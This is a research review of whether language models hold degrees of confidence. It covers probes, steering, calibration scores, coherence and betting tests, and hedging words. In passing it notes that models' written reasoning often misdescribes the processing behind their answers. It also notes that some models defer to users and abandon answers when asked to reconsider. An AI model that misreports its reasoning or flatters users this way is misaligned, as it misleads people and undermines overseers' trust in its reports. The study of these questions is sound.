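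Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of principle that philosophers use to decide what an inner state represents. *Information* principles concern what the state correlates with under the relevant conditions, while *use* principles concern the processing and behaviour it leads to. A successful probe shows only that the state carries the information. A probe could also recover the length of a question, which the model might use only to set the length of its reply.

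### Four criteria and one set of readings

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether an inner representation is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser extent, and the better it meets them, the more sense it makes to call it a belief. They mostly discuss representations that mark sentences as true or false, so the criteria need some adapting before they apply to degrees of confidence.

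The following example uses invented numbers. A model has answered 400 questions, and researchers have turned each answer into a sentence, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". They have found a quantity inside the model that runs from 0 to 1, and they measure it once while the model processes each sentence and once while it processes that sentence's negation.

| Answers (100 of each kind) | Reading for the sentence | Reading for its negation | Number right |
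|---|---|---|---|
| Famous capitals | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90 |
| Obscure capitals | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60 |
| Three-digit multiplications | 0.9 | 0.7 | 50 |
| Five-digit multiplications | 0.6 | 0.5 | 20 |

*Accuracy* requires the readings to be reasonably accurate on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. If the quantity only marks sentences as true or false, most of the sentences it marks as true should be true. If it is a credence, Herrmann and Levinstein ask that it do well on a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which is a way of scoring forecasts that gives people the best expected score for reporting their actual credence. The best-known example, the Brier score, can be written as a penalty. If you report *x*, the penalty is (1 − *x*)² if the claim is true and *x*² if it is false. With a credence of *p*, you should expect a penalty of

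$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2$$

which is smallest when *x* equals *p*. If your credence is 0.7, for example, you expect a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

The readings have an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.165 for capitals and 0.365 for multiplications. The score for multiplications is worse than the 0.25 that a constant reading of 0.5 would get. Yet within each topic, answers with a reading of 0.9 are right more often than answers with a reading of 0.6. This ordering seems to be a better test of an internal scale than the Brier score. Someone who is wildly overconfident about arithmetic still has degrees of confidence about it, so a bad Brier score might only mean that the model is overconfident too.

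Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, which would be fairer to one that had read a lot of falsehoods, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, though, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to check online.

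*Coherence* requires the readings to fit together as beliefs should. Sentences that mean the same should get the same reading, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should match "the dog is to the left of the cup". The representation should also cover logical combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". For degrees of confidence, Herrmann and Levinstein require the readings to obey the rules of probability, at least approximately, so the readings for a sentence and its negation should add up to 1.

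The readings for a statement about capitals and its negation add up to 1, but those for three-digit multiplications add up to 1.6. If these were betting rates, the model would pay 90 cents and 70 cents for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay a dollar, and so lose 60 cents. A weaker test uses only order. If a model is more confident in one answer than in another, it should be less confident in the negation of the first than in the negation of the second. The readings for capitals pass, because 0.9 is above 0.6 and, for the negations, 0.1 is below 0.4. The readings for multiplications fail, because they are higher for the three-digit ones whether or not the sentence contains a "not". So the quantity seems to track something that a sentence and its negation share, and the length of the numbers is a likely candidate.

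Coherence alone is not enough to make an inner quantity a scale of confidence either. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a quantity could track what most Westerners believe and still be perfectly coherent. Incoherence in a model's words is also hard to interpret. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites 2025 work by Freedman and Toni suggesting that the credences models report break basic rules of probability, while *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models more often give consistent answers about their beliefs. Inconsistent reports could come from an incoherent inner quantity, from a coherent one that the model reports badly, or from no such quantity at all.

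*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading to work across topics. If a high value meant "true" for sentences about cities but "false" for sentences about plants, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two formats. They report weak evidence that current models lack uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the activations seemed to separate true from false differently for positive and negative sentences about cities. For degrees, uniformity should mean that a given reading has about the same chance of being right on any topic. In the table, multiplications with a reading of 0.9 are right less often than capitals with a reading of 0.6.

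Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, because we could hardly read a model that used a new format for every sentence. Uniformity is also needed to compare confidence across topics. Suppose a model has time to double-check only one of two answers, an obscure capital or a three-digit multiplication. It should check the multiplication, but if it went by the quantity in the table, it would check the capital. A model might have a separate scale for each topic that works well within that topic, but it couldn't use those scales to make this choice without something that relates them.

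*Use* requires the model to tend to use the representation, in a role appropriate to belief, when it generates text. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and checking how the output changes. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, someone is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it recommend the newspaper, that is evidence of use.

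For an internal scale, the size of the effect matters too. Suppose a model is allowed to decline questions, and it attempts half of those about obscure capitals. Researchers then try *steering*, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to the activations to see how behaviour changes. As they raise the reading from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the share of questions the model attempts rises from 50 per cent to 60, 72 and 85 per cent. When they do the same with multiplications, the model still attempts every problem at every reading.

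That would be good evidence that the quantity affects what the model does with capitals, but the quantity might be boldness rather than confidence. To find out, the researchers could reverse the task and ask the model to answer only the questions it is unsure about. More confidence should then make it answer fewer questions, whereas more boldness should make it answer more. The researchers could also look for effects on other tasks. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not name the Eiffel Tower when it had to complete "Rome has a tower called". A change to a model's confidence might likewise affect some tasks and not others.

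If the quantity passed the reversed task, there would be strong reason to call it a scale of confidence about capitals, but still not about arithmetic. In arithmetic, the reading rises for a sentence and its negation together, and changing it has no effect. These are bigger problems than the bad Brier score, which could reflect overconfidence.

The criteria also help to separate confidence from emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to representations of emotions in language models and finds the strongest evidence for the criterion of use. Accuracy has no direct analogue for emotions, because there is no fact that a representation of an emotion could be correct about. Confidence in a claim can be too high or too low for how often such claims are true. So if a graded quantity made a model's answers more cautious but wasn't connected to any claim that could be true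 or false, it would be more like anxiety than doubt.

### What a log of a model's thoughts would need

The four criteria apply to a quantity that someone has already found. Chalmers describes a more ambitious project, *propositional interpretability*, which aims to work out a system's attitudes to claims from its internal workings. He wants researchers to build a *thought logger*, a program that lists a system's attitudes as they arise. His example log for a chess program includes the goal of winning the game and the entry "Judge (credence 0.8): If I move Qf8, I will win".

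The idea goes back to 1974, when David Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes and desires, and to what degree, from all the physical facts about him. Nobody knows that much about a person. With a language model, researchers can see every weight and activation and rerun the computation with changes, so they at least have the data that Lewis imagined. They still need a theory for inferring beliefs and desires from that data, and Chalmers thinks nobody has a complete one.

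Each part of the entry about the queen requires something different, and one requirement is that the number belong to the right claim. Suppose a model writes that Greg lives in Italy and his sister lives in Spain, and its activations contain a quantity that rises with uncertainty. We could not tell from it whether the model was unsure about Greg, about his sister or about how to spell their names. Chalmers discusses a method by Feng and colleagues that might help. They train one probe to detect names, another to detect countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. As Chalmers describes it, the method yields a list of claims without degrees, but one could try to attach a degree to each claim in a similar way.

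The number also has to measure confidence rather than another attitude, such as desire. Suppose a chess program has 0.8 next to "I will win." Steering could help show whether 0.8 is how likely the program thinks it is to win or how much it wants to win. Lowering the number should make the program look for a different move if the number is a likelihood, but care less about finding one if it is a desire.

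The degree of confidence may be the hardest part to establish. To train a probe, researchers need examples for which they already know the right output. For a board game they can look at the board, but for a credence the right output would be the model's own credence, which is what they are trying to find. So they train the probe on right and wrong answers instead. The probe then estimates how likely an answer is to be right given the activations, and it can do this better than the model can. Similarly, a teacher may be able to predict from a pupil's frown which sums he will get wrong, even if the pupil has no idea. A probe could therefore output 0.7 even if the model has no such degree of confidence.

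Chalmers also considers training a second network to break activations down into millions of features, many of which seem to stand for a single thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. One of these features might encode the model's uncertainty, though he does not find it obvious that the method picks out attitudes of this kind. He also considers models that reason in writing, which produce something like a thought log, sometimes with probabilities in it. That writing often misdescribes the processing behind the answer and leaves out a lot.

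Chalmers answers the objection that language models have no minds, and therefore no attitudes to log, by saying that the project can use *generalized* attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat represents the temperature and in some sense has a goal, without believing or wanting anything. His reply seems right for an internal scale, which doesn't require consciousness either. Whether such a scale deserves the name "credence" is a further question.

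### Three claims about credences in language models

Keeling and Street take up that further question. They defend claims about what researchers mean when they attribute credences to language models, whether such credences exist, and whether current methods can measure them.

The claim about meaning is that these attributions are generally literal. When researchers write that a model is 75 per cent confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, they mean that it has a degree of confidence in that claim, of the same kind as a person's. The sentences read that way, and researchers support them with measurements, as they would other factual claims. Keeling and Street also rule out two other readings. The sentences can't be shorthand for predictions about the next token, because researchers attribute credences about films and many other subjects. They also don't just describe useful numbers that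 one can get a model to produce, because many researchers say they want honest models and distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person.

The best objection is that people can hope to measure something without thinking it is there yet. A researcher who wants future models to report their confidence honestly may have no view about whether today's models have any. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's credence as the standard for judging the model's behaviour, and explicitly does not assume that the model's actual state fits that definition. Keeling and Street allow for exceptions, so one paper doesn't refute them, but their claim would become less true of the field if more researchers wrote this way.

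Keeling and Street think it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences. By a credence they mean a real inner state that helps to explain behaviour, which could exist in a computer as well as in a brain. One argument for credences is that they would explain what models can do. For example, a model can navigate a simulated building by typing "move left" and "move right", and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. Keeling and Street think this argument is too quick, because statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability. They give some weight to probes that predict whether sentences are true, but point out that such a probe would also succeed if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true claims.

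Some critics would say that "plausible" is too generous, since all a language model does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things as a by-product. A model may likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. The reply seems correct, but it shows only that a model could have beliefs and gives no reason to expect them to come in degrees.

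Keeling and Street also note that a model could represent claims as true or false without attaching any degree to them, and still vary its answers. This could happen if a language model is, as *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) describes it, a mixture of views, each with its own probability, instead of a single coherent view. Suppose a model names Fincher in 70 out of 100 attempts. It might have a confidence of 0.7 every time, or it might take a definite view on each attempt, for Fincher in 70 of them and for someone else in the rest. Both would produce the same counts, but one could tell them apart by examining the model's internal state during a single attempt, or by offering it a chance to decline partway through its answer.

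Their third claim is that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may produce mostly false attributions. These methods are asking the model for a number, counting how often it repeats an answer, and looking at token probabilities. Besides the problems with random sampling and phrasing, a setting that many programs use, *top-p sampling*, can distort the counts. It keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their total probability to exceed a threshold. Suppose a model gives "Fincher" a probability of 0.6, "Tarantino" 0.25 and "Coppola" 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, the program keeps only "Fincher", so the model gives that answer 100 times out of 100. With a threshold of 1, it would give that answer about 60 times.

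Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid this distortion by keeping all the tokens. But they say researchers still lack an explanation of why the model's credences should show up in the counts at all.

One can object that a rough measure can still support rough claims. If a model's credence is 0.71, it is false that the credence is 0.75, but it may be true that the model is fairly confident, or more confident about Fincher than about the television station. Scientists also trust rough measures more when several of them agree. This objection answers the worry about random reports quite well, since the average of many reports can be informative even if each one is partly luck. But agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Keeling and Street point out, all three depend on the model's output probabilities. They could agree because they share that source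 rather than because they measure a credence.

### From having beliefs to having stronger ones

A shorter way to decide whether AI systems have beliefs is to apply existing accounts of belief to them. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) do this for *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with files for memories, goals and plans. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues put in a simulated town called Smallville in 2023. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do and used their suggestions.

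On most accounts of belief, this agent seems to have beliefs. Dispositionalists think that having beliefs and desires means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true, and the agent acts in ways that tend to bring about a party. Interpretivists require only that beliefs and desires make good sense of the agent's behaviour, and that behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning the party. Representationalists require inner representations with suitable effects, and the agent's files contain English sentences that affect what it does, so its language of thought is English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note some exceptions. Schwitzgebel's account also requires dispositions to have conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer. Psychofunctionalists might exclude the agent because it works so differently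 from a human brain. And a language model without the files may not have stable enough desires to count as an agent at all.

Suppose the agent's memory contains the sentences "The baker will come to the party" and "The mayor will come to the party". On these accounts, the agent believes both, but whether it believes one more strongly depends on which account we choose.

The dispositionalist's answer extends most easily to degrees of confidence. If an agent keeps a chair for the baker but asks the mayor again before setting a place, then on this view it is more confident that the baker will come. An interpretivist can agree, provided that a difference in confidence makes better sense of the agent's whole pattern of behavior than a difference in how much it cares about each guest.

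The representationalist needs more than stored sentences, because the sentences don't come with strengths. The Smallville agents score their memories, but for importance. The mayor's visit may be extremely important and still very doubtful. The agent could instead store the sentence "The mayor will probably come". That would give it a belief about probability, which Holton or Lennertz might accept as enough, but it would not give the original belief a strength. So the argument that language agents have beliefs doesn't show, on a representational account, that their beliefs come in degrees. The strengths might be in the activations of the language model that reads the files, but we would still need to find a quantity there that meets the four criteria.

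Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, directly tested whether one degree of belief can make sense of a model's choices. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is lying in the party game Werewolf, and how social science experiments turned out. They used 16 prompts for each case. Some asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision and either stated a threshold, stated how bad each kind of mistake would be, or framed the decision as a bet. A threshold of one third, for example, should lead to the same choice as being told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

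They then assumed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. For a yes-or-no decision *a*, they used the formula

$$\log\frac{\Pr(a=\text{yes})}{\Pr(a=\text{no})} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where α and β are constants that they fitted separately for each prompt. If β is positive, a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely, and a larger β makes the choice depend more sharply on whether *z* is above some threshold. Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Less capable models did much worse. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

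The bets fit the same number, *z*, as the stated probabilities. This partly answers Herrmann and Levinstein, who doubted that bets could reveal a language model's beliefs, since a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. For a dispositionalist or an interpretivist, the fit is good evidence that the belief has a strength. A representationalist can reply that *z* is a number in Smolin and Wilder's statistics and need not exist in the model. Two inner quantities that always rose and fell together would produce the same results, and so would a table of consistent canned responses.

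Smolin and Wilder also let models begin to reason about a case, made several copies at that point, and measured each copy's degree of belief separately. They found that the degree could change a good deal during the reasoning. If so, a probe reading taken before the reasoning and a bet made after it could differ even if both came from the same scale, so researchers should compare the two at the same point.

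## What can be learned from a model's words and choices alone

Companies usually offer their strongest language models only as a service, so outsiders can't see the activations. Outsiders can still check a model's answers against the facts, ask for its confidence in several forms, change the evidence it sees, and repeat the same question many times. Some results would count against the wording-only hypothesis, that no internal scale lies behind the words, and others against the read-out hypothesis, that the words come from such a scale. The unread-scale hypothesis, that a scale exists but doesn't affect the words, is harder to test this way because such a scale can show up only in other behaviour.

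### Two models with the same record

Imagine two models, Reader and Sorter, that answer the same 100 questions, 50 about geography and 50 about history. Each model says "almost certain" for 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and "maybe" for the other 50, 25 of which are right. Reader chooses its words based on an inner estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Sorter just says "almost certain" about geography and "maybe" about history.

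If "almost certain" means 0.9 and "maybe" means 0.5, both models are perfectly calibrated. They also have the same AUROC, about 0.74, because AUROC depends only on the counts above. The models differ when we look at each topic separately.

| Topic and wording | Reader | Sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Geography, "almost certain" | 29 right out of 30 | 45 right out of 50 |
| Geography, "maybe" | 16 right out of 20 | never |
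| History, "almost certain" | 16 right out of 20 | never |
| History, "maybe" | 9 right out of 30 | 25 right out of 50 |

Sorter and Reader each answer 45 of 50 geography questions and 25 of 50 history questions correctly. Sorter uses the same words for every geography answer, so its words can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and its AUROC within geography is 0.5. The same is true for history. Reader's AUROC is 0.72 within geography and 0.74 within history.

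Now suppose Sorter has a better rule. It uses "almost certain" for the capitals of large countries and "maybe" for those of small ones, and likewise divides history questions by century. With well-chosen cues, Sorter could match every number in Reader's column. We could respond by comparing large countries only with each other, but a rule that also used the length of the question would divide those too. Ten cues with two values each would allow 1,024 groups, but we have only 100 questions.

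If Sorter uses enough cues, it also becomes unclear whether it is still just following a rule. It could combine hundreds of cues into a number that closely tracked its chance of being right. That number would be an internal scale if Sorter used it wherever the likelihood of an answer mattered, but not if Sorter used it only to choose the adverb.

Real models now get good overall scores. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76 per cent of the time, with an expected calibration error of 0.069 and a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better for both). An equally accurate model that stated 0.76 for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.182, so Opus's stated confidence was informative. The older Claude Sonnet 4 was right 58 per cent of the time and had a Brier score of 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.244 it would have got by always stating 0.58. However, Sorter also scores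 better than it would by always stating the same confidence (0.17 against 0.21), so a good score doesn't show that a model is like Reader.

### The same question with different answers

A more direct way to remove the cues in a question is to keep the question the same and change the answer. Sorter would be equally confident in every answer to a given question, whereas Reader should usually be more confident in the right one. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that models' confidence in the standard correct answer was 5.6 percentage points higher than in a wrong answer another model had given to the same question. The difference is small, but a rule that used only the question would produce none. Some of it may come from familiar phrasing, since the models' confidence also depended on how a correct answer was worded. The models' own correct answers matched the standard form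 77 per cent of the time and the first alternative form only 18 per cent.

When a model had answered a question incorrectly, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much confidence as the correct answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which includes a similar test on a small model, concludes that "the model is confident in what it said, not in what is true". *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) states much the same conclusion in its title.

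A model that is more confident in its own mistakes than in those of others may still have an internal scale, since people show the same bias. If a model believes its wrong answer is right, the read-out hypothesis predicts that it will express confidence in that answer. The wording-only hypothesis can also explain the pattern, because people who have just written down an answer seldom go on to call it unlikely, and a model could have picked up that habit. One could test the two hypotheses by showing the model its own answer as if it came from a stranger. The habit should then have much less effect, while a real estimate should stay roughly the same.

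### Words, numbers and comparisons

If one inner quantity determines a model's adverbs, its percentages and its choices, they should largely agree. If there is no such quantity, the model could have a separate habit for each, using adverbs as encyclopedias do and percentages as weather forecasts do. On the unread-scale hypothesis, a model's choices might agree with one another but not with its words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examines one such choice, the decision to decline a question.

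It is hard to tell whether a single word agrees with a number. *MetaFaith* (2025) lists "likely" at 0.71 and "probable" at 0.68, and few people would notice if a speaker swapped them. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent, so a model that says "possible" and then "70 per cent" is not clearly contradicting itself.

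*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models had to estimate how probable a speaker thought a statement was. The models gave the same phrase a higher number when they believed the statement themselves. This makes their translations of words into numbers less reliable, but it is also weak evidence that something like the model's own view affects its numbers, even when the question is about someone else.

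One can avoid translation by asking the model which of two answers it is more confident in. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) proposes doing this for many pairs and computing a score for each answer from the results, much as one might rank football teams from their matches. It argues that a model may find such comparisons easier than deciding between 85 and 90 per cent.

The comparisons also test the read-out hypothesis. Suppose a model says it is surer of Obama's birth year than of the capital of Bhutan, surer of the capital of Bhutan than of the television station, and surer of the television station than of Obama's birth year. No single scale of confidence could produce all three answers. A few such cycles among near-ties would not matter much, but frequent cycles among very different questions would count against the hypothesis. The absence of cycles would be weaker evidence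 in its favour, because a rule that always favoured the more famous name would never produce one.

The best evidence that different measures of a model's confidence agree is probably still Smolin and Wilder's finding that a single number per case could predict how capable models responded to stated thresholds, bets and requests for a probability. Other results are less consistent. *Not One Belief* (2026) measured how the probability of a model's answer and its stated confidence changed during a conversation. In one test with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the answer became more probable while stated confidence failed to rise in 172 cases out of 200, and in 51 of those cases stated confidence fell. This shows that the two measures can diverge, but it doesn't establish that they usually do, since other models didn't follow the same pattern and one, Phi-4, moved the other way.

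*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' stated confidence with their tendency to keep an answer when asked to reconsider. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral overstated their confidence and often changed their answers. The paper concluded that such models have no "internally coherent sense of confidence". This seems too strong, because keeping an answer is a poor measure of confidence in a model that has learned to defer to users, and a model that overstates its confidence may still have a coherent scale. The models are also old. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) asked models to judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. With its prompts, stated confidence fitted the models' judgements better in newer models than in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

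### A claim and its opposite

A model that bases its words on a credence of 0.7 for a claim should state about 0.3 for the opposite claim. It may not do so if its words are only a habit. Sorter would say "almost certain" about both "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and its denial, because both are about geography.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) tested three small open models in simulations of how opinions spread. Each simulated person sees a claim, its own earlier probability and its neighbours' probabilities, then states a new probability. Suppose the claim is that a token is red, the earlier probability was 0.7, and the neighbours say 0.8 and 0.6. Imel and Qi also present the same situation with the opposite claim, that the token is blue, so the earlier probability becomes 0.3 and the neighbours say 0.2 and 0.4. The two new probabilities should add up to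 1. For one of the models, Qwen3-4B, pairs from a running simulation added up to 1.18 on average. In a more controlled test, all three models failed, and switching to the opposite claim caused a discrepancy two to ten times as large as rephrasing the claim did.

The models seem to lean towards whichever claim they are shown. A habit could easily explain this, but it doesn't rule out a scale. If Qwen had a perfectly coherent scale and added 0.09 to every value before reporting it, its pairs would also add up to 1.18. One would then have to check whether the lean is the same for every claim. Passing the test wouldn't show much on its own either, because a model that always answers 0.5 is perfectly consistent, as Imel and Qi point out.

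Much stronger models do much better. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. When a model gave separate probabilities for every member of a set of alternatives, these typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. Potash then set a harder test. In one problem, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. One of them, a newspaper, may be careful or careless, and the model has to judge this from the evidence. Its answers should satisfy

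$$P(\text{closes}) = P(\text{careful})\,P(\text{closes} \mid \text{careful}) + P(\text{careless})\,P(\text{closes} \mid \text{careless})$$

The correct value here is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 0.307. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so that no model could adjust one answer to fit another. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by only 1.5 percentage points from what its other answers implied, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9 points.

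Less coherent models can fail in two ways. Two of them, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had equally large discrepancies on average. When Potash reworded the questions, GLM's discrepancies mostly scattered around zero, as expected if its answers came from a coherent scale with some noise. Gemini's more often stayed away from zero, in different directions for different problems, which a constant lean like the one imagined for Qwen can't explain.

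The coherence of the best models does not show that they have credences, because the problems came with the facts needed to solve them. When the simpler problems stated every probability, all seven models were almost perfectly coherent, presumably because they calculated the answers. Holton would say that such a model has beliefs about probability and calculates well with them. It need not have any degree of confidence in its own answers. A better test of whether it has such confidence would use claims it has to remember, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

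Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. They measured incoherence by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. One model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to "a small fall or a small rise", although the first two add up to 0.7833. The guaranteed profit was about 100 times as high for the least coherent model as for the most coherent one, but the models' Brier scores, which measure forecast error, only ranged from 0.197 to 0.216.

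Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the incoherence of the model they studied most closely by a factor of about ten. If a model's numbers come from an inner estimate, these details must be affecting either that estimate or the way the model reports it. Andrews and Sarkar also warn that the coherence of a model's responses may be weak evidence of what it really believes.

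### Stronger and weaker evidence

People should be more confident of a claim when they have better evidence for it. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, a study from the NAACL conference on computational linguistics, examined whether models follow this principle. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o science questions together with passages that contained the right answer, in four kinds of pairs:

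- one passage came from a reputable source, and the other from an anonymous post or a private individual
- one was detailed, and the other general
- one reported recent findings, and the other older ones
- one described a controlled experiment, and the other what a witness saw

The stronger passage raised the models' stated confidence (*p* = 0.015) and made them more consistent across repeated answers (*p* = 0.038), but it did not reliably raise token probabilities. Each *p*-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

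A reader with degrees of confidence should behave this way, but a model with only graded wording might too. Text about a controlled experiment at a famous university usually sounds more confident than a stranger's post, and the model could be matching that tone. The accuracy results suggest that tone had some effect. The reputable and detailed passages raised stated confidence, but the models were right more often with the anonymous and general ones. With recent findings and experiments, both confidence and accuracy rose. The greater consistency is harder to explain by tone alone, since it concerns which answers the models gave and not how they described them.

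Kim and colleagues also tried passages that had nothing to do with the question. With these, GPT-3.5-turbo's average confidence on the science questions fell from 0.85 to 0.71. They count this against the models, and an ideal reasoner would indeed have ignored the passages. But the passages also lowered the model's accuracy, from 67 to 53 per cent, so its lower confidence was partly appropriate, at least as an estimate of its own chance of being right.

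The same model did much worse on school mathematics. Without any help, it stated an average confidence of 0.74 but was right 8 per cent of the time. When Kim and colleagues gave it misleading explanations, its confidence rose to 0.93 and its accuracy fell to 2 per cent. These stated confidences seem unlikely to come from an accurate inner estimate, though a thoroughly misled model might actually be that confident.

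A better test would change the strength of the evidence without changing its tone. Suppose a coin lands heads 6 times in 10 tosses in one prompt and 60 times in 100 in another. If every bias was equally likely to begin with, the probability that the coin favours heads is about 0.73 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. The two prompts sound alike, so a model that relied on tone would express the same confidence in both. A model could still pass by doing the calculation, so the test should also include cases where the model can't easily calculate the probability.

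*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared the changes in models' probabilities with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. Larger models followed the rule more closely, with a correlation of 0.91 between consistency and the logarithm of model size, but every model changed its probabilities too little. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a model the same observations in different orders. The model's confidence often fell before it recovered, which need not be a mistake, because surprising evidence should lower a person's confidence too. But the order also affected the model's final estimate, so the estimate did not depend only on the total evidence.

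### Hedging words and repeated samples

If a model's words come from a scale that also affects its answers, it should hedge more when its answers vary more between attempts. In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested this by comparing how decisive a statement sounded with how often new answers contradicted it. But a model might say "perhaps" when its answers were very consistent and "surely" when they weren't, and anyone who knew this could still tell from its words how consistent its answers were.

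Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, therefore worked out what each hedging word meant for each model. Suppose a model says "probably" in three answers about geography, and when asked the same questions again, its new answers don't contradict the originals 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. "Probably" then has a value of 0.8, the average, for that model and topic. They calculated these values for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions, and included answers with no hedge.

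If a model picks its words from a scale, "probably" should have roughly the same value in geography as in medicine, and a different value from "perhaps". Liu and Cohan found that words kept fairly stable values within a single set of questions. For GPT-5, a word's value on one part of a set predicted the model's consistency on another part with an average error of 0.11. When they used values from one set to predict consistency on a different set, the error rose to 0.26. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose only from 0.08 to 0.12.

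The models were worse at distinguishing between hedges. The values of a model's hedges typically differed from one another by only 8 to 29 per cent of their average, although the consistency of its answers ranged from almost none to complete. Most models ranked the words in a similar order across topics, partly because answers with no hedge tend to be consistent. The similarity is therefore weaker evidence of even an ordinal scale than it seems. When unhedged answers were excluded, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

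So a hedge from one of these models is often a sign that it is not fully settled on an answer, but the choice between "probably" and "perhaps" adds little information. A model that decided only whether to hedge, and then picked a phrase for style, would produce much the same pattern. So would a model of the kind Holton's view suggests, which treats some claims as settled and others as open, without finer degrees. The values for larger models tended to form several clusters, which is some evidence of finer distinctions, but the clusters were close together.

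Liu and Cohan measure consistency, which is not the same as confidence. A model might repeat the same mistake a hundred times while having some internal sign that it is unreliable on that subject. In that case, "maybe" would be the right word even though its answers never vary. The low agreement between the model's words and its sampled answers is therefore stronger evidence against the view that the words report how much the answers vary than against the view that they report some other estimate.

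How often a model is right when it uses a given phrase also depends on the topic. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) reports that this rate rises and falls with the model's overall accuracy on a set of questions. For example, answers marked "probably" might be right 90 per cent of the time on an easy quiz and 50 per cent on a hard one. Sorter could behave like this if its rule did not distinguish between the quizzes. Reader could too, if it used "probably" for the answers it was less sure of than the others in the same quiz.

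### What training can change

Developers can also train a model to match the confidence it expresses to the consistency of its sampled answers. Research on training models to state calibrated probabilities goes back at least to 2022, with work by Kadavath and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues. A more recent method, from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), samples many answers to each question, measures how consistent they are, adds a matching phrase, and trains the model on the result. For example, an answer with a confidence below 0.1 gets the phrase "It is impossible." The training is meant to change how the model hedges without changing what it answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) pursues a similar goal by rewarding models during training.

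Prompts can also change how a model hedges, but not always for the better. Earlier work had found that telling models they have good access to their own uncertainty makes their hedges better match the consistency of their answers, judged by human standards. Liu and Cohan told some models the same thing and found that, judged by the models' own usage, the different hedging words became harder to tell apart.

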